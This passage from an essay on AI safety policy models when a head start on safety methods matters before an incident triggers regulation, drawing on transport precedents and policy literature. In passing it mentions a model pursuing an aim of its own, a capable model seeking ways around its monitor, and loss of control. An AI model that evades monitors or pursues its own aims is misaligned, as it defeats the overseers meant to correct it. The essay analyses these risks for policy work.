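| One incident a year | 9 points | 21 deaths prevented |
| 5 percent chance that the government chooses the method | 14 points | 7 deaths prevented |
| Rule lasts 2 years | 14 points | 7 deaths prevented |
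| Rule lasts 30 years | 14 points | 107 deaths prevented |
| Method allows 20 more deaths a year than the fallback | 14 points | 7 deaths caused |

With these dates, a head start helps most at about 0.4 incidents a year. It helps less when incidents are very rare, because the method will probably arrive before one happens even without a head start. It also helps less when they are very frequent, because one will probably happen before the method arrives even with a head start.

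How long the rule lasts matters more, because it determines how much harm results from missing an incident. Suppose the government is certain to choose the method once it is ready, and every new incident reopens the question. The average wait from when researchers finish to the next incident is 1/r, or 3.3 years, no matter when they finish. Finishing a year sooner therefore brings the rule forward by one year on average and prevents 100 deaths, the same number that one more year of use prevents.

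Now suppose the requirements set after the first incident stay fixed for as long as the rule lasts. The same head start prevents 28 deaths under a 2-year rule, 142 under a 10-year rule and 427 under a 30-year rule. The break-even point is about seven years, so incidents add to the value of early research only if the first rule is hard to change, as it was for TCAS and TPWS but not for airbags.

The deadline in the model is the day of the incident, which is probably too strict. In the historical cases, the median delay between disaster and requirement was 17 months. If researchers could use those months to finish, the chance of finishing in time would be 62 percent for the slower method and 84 percent for the faster one. The head start would then help about 1.5 times as much as it does under the stricter deadline.

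It also assumes that safety research does not affect how often incidents happen. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that some of this research makes models more capable. For example, they warn that training models on what users prefer can do this, because users prefer smarter models. If the work that brought the method forward by a year also raised the incident rate from 0.3 to 0.45, the chance of being in time would still be 41 percent.

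### Would someone else have done the work?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that early work on specific methods was the best use of researchers' time. He suggested that such work might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, because it could address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach, other people might do it anyway, and better tools might make it easier. He preferred to start by attracting people and money that the field could redirect as it learned more. He made an exception for research in which each stage depends on the one before, since adding people late cannot shorten it much.

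Ord was thinking about risks 25 to 35 years away. His worry about the wrong approach is weaker now that researchers can test methods on models much closer to the ones that concern them, but his point about tools is stronger because AI now speeds up research. A method that takes a team a year to develop today might soon take much less time, in which case a year of work now would give less than a year's head start.

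Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to favor early work anyway. If a danger arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on it, so each person's contribution matters more. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem grows with the logarithm of the total work, which makes the value of a little extra work proportional to 1 ÷ total work. He then compared work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for one where it arrives in the following 50:

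relative value = relative likelihood × relative usefulness of today's work × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

A few of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which made work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the later one, although they thought the early scenario much less likely. In a second model, where early work attracts more people later, work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt called the models crude, and the estimates varied enough to reverse the answer. But the reasoning also applies to incidents, because an early incident leaves less time for someone else to produce the same method.

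Whether someone else would develop a safety method also depends on who pays for it and who benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably underinvest in exploratory safety research, because the costs come first and competitors share the results. Small improvements to established techniques are more likely to happen anyway. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that university researchers are well placed to work on interpretability, because they can publish it and don't need the largest models. An outside researcher who wants to make a method arrive sooner should therefore probably avoid improving the filters that companies already need to sell their models.

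### If the incident comes first

A government with no suitable safety method could still stop the activity, and with AI it could do so quickly. The export controls of June 2026 took two models offline without any new law. Lifting such an order would be harder. After an incident in which a model pursued an aim of its own, the obvious condition for lifting the order would be proof that the next version would not do the same, and no test can prove that. The suspension might last a long time, as it did for the 737 MAX, or end after a fix that did not work, as it did for Waymo.

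A weaker substitute would be politically easier. A government might require more audits and stricter filters, which would help against misuse but much less against a model with the wrong aims. It might also ban public releases while companies went on training and using stronger models internally. Such a ban could slow development by reducing revenue, but outsiders would also learn less about what the models do.

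The remaining option is to require an unfinished method by a deadline. A law might give developers three years to start verifying the aims of every new model. If a regulator had to certify the method, companies would probably miss the deadline, as railroads did with positive train control. Without certification, they could comply by using a test that does not work, much as aircraft owners did with locator transmitters. A bad test could do more harm than a bad transmitter, because people might give a model more power after it passed.

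### If the method comes first

When a safety method is ready, lawmakers are tempted to require it too soon. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a law with a fixed threshold would still have needed an amendment. They also cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

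*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* describes a related risk, a "regulatory ratchet" in which sensible early rules create an apparatus that keeps expanding. Its examples include financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after the September 11 attacks.

The other danger is that safety work gives false reassurance. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged the objection that such work could lead companies to release models earlier. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort at all, but agreed that the field should guard against a false sense of security.

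*AI Safety* (2024) takes the objection further with the example of a climber who uses chalk. The chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls, and the fall is more dangerous. Similarly, if an AI system is bound to fail eventually and a safety measure only postpones the failure until the system is more powerful, the measure makes the outcome worse. The conclusion follows from those assumptions, but they are very strong. The argument fails if the measure prevents the disaster altogether, or if people use the extra time to develop something better. It applies best to a safeguard that hides small failures without removing their cause, because hiding them also removes the incidents that might have prompted a better rule.

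A method can also be ready but not used by the companies that most need it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt new safety methods more readily than reckless ones. The cautious companies then carry the burden and may lose ground to the others. This is a reason to want a mandate, which binds both, rather than to publish a method and hope that companies use it.

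### The debate over warning shots

People who work on AI policy use the term *warning shot* for an incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. They disagree about how much to rely on one.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that a crisis could produce serious international rules if governments prepare for it, though it does not call crises desirable. It recommends drafting treaties in advance, settling their scope and main duties and including sections that governments can select to suit the crisis. The precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a family of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft of the amendment was ready years before countries agreed to it.

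Chatham House compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017 and COVID-19. It concludes that the response to all three depended on institutions and monitoring that already existed, and that attempts to build them afterward are likely to fail. Three cases are weak evidence, but Chernobyl and the ozone treaty fit the same pattern. Chatham House also wants governments to fund some technologies before they are urgently needed, such as chips that report how people are using them, which extends Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument to enforcement tools.

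The *If Anyone Builds It* website argues that a useful warning is unlikely. On this view, a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive and learn from. A survivable disaster would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that they must build better AI to defend against the next one. COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though few researchers do them.

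The same page gives an example of a prepared plan being adopted for bad reasons. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and the September 11 attacks gave them the opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. This example supports the idea that governments turn to existing plans after a shock, but it shows that the plan may not address what happened.

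In the model, these doubts reduce the number of incidents in which a head start would help. If half of all first incidents were too unclear to act on or too severe to survive, a head start would be worth half as much. The doubters want governments to halt the most advanced development now rather than wait for an incident, and neither side concludes that preparation is pointless.

Winter and Bullock would have governments prepare general capacities rather than particular safety techniques. They argue that governments cannot predict which safeguards advanced AI will need, but can predict that governments will need expert staff, secure ways to share information and legal authority, all of which take years to build. They favor rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, and rules that require companies to manage a risk but let them choose how. They would also let agencies define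 "frontier model" instead of fixing the definition in statute.

In a shorter version of the essay, Bullock (2026) concedes that libertarians may expect a government with flexible powers to invent reasons to use them. One reader replied that the harder problem is deciding when to use the powers. An agency also can't require adequate safeguards until someone has developed them. But flexible powers would let an agency replace its first requirement within a year or two, so finishing a method before an incident would matter less, and the best method would be more likely to become law eventually.

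### Where the comparison with transport fails

The historical cases concern machines that changed slowly. A TCAS unit that worked in 1990 still worked on the same airplane in 2000, but an AI safeguard can become inadequate when the next model appears. Suppose researchers finish a method in two years and it remains adequate for one more. With an average of 0.3 incidents a year, the chance that the first incident happens while the method is adequate is 14 percent. It would be 55 percent if the method never went out of date. Research on methods that will still work on stronger models may therefore be worth more than a faster fix for current ones.

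Intent also matters more for AI safeguards than for TCAS, which nothing is trying to defeat in an ordinary midair collision. Criminals search for ways around a misuse filter, and a capable model may look for ways around its monitor. Attackers can learn from a detailed public standard what they have to beat. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend making attacks steadily harder instead of expecting a perfect defense. A rule that requires regular attacks by hired testers would probably stay effective longer than one that specifies a filter.

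Transport regulators could learn from one accident after another because no crash threatened everyone. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk roughly as:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

Some writers argue that if people lost control of a very powerful AI system, they might be unable to cope at all. A safety method that became compulsory only after such an event would be useless. Smaller incidents, such as the break-ins of 2026, leave time to respond, but learning from them requires knowing the cause. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* website, AI companies usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

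The small number of AI companies is an advantage. Positive train control had to work across dozens of railroads, whereas Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have applied to about five developers, each sending an email every few months. A developer can also add a safeguard to every copy of a model on its own computers without waiting for owners to retrofit it. But the same companies hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail, so after an incident a government may depend on getting evidence from the company responsible.

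That advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies and users can remove many of the safeguards that came with them. A rule written after an incident could cover the next release, but for models already in circulation, governments would have to protect the likely targets instead, for example by fixing the software the models could attack.
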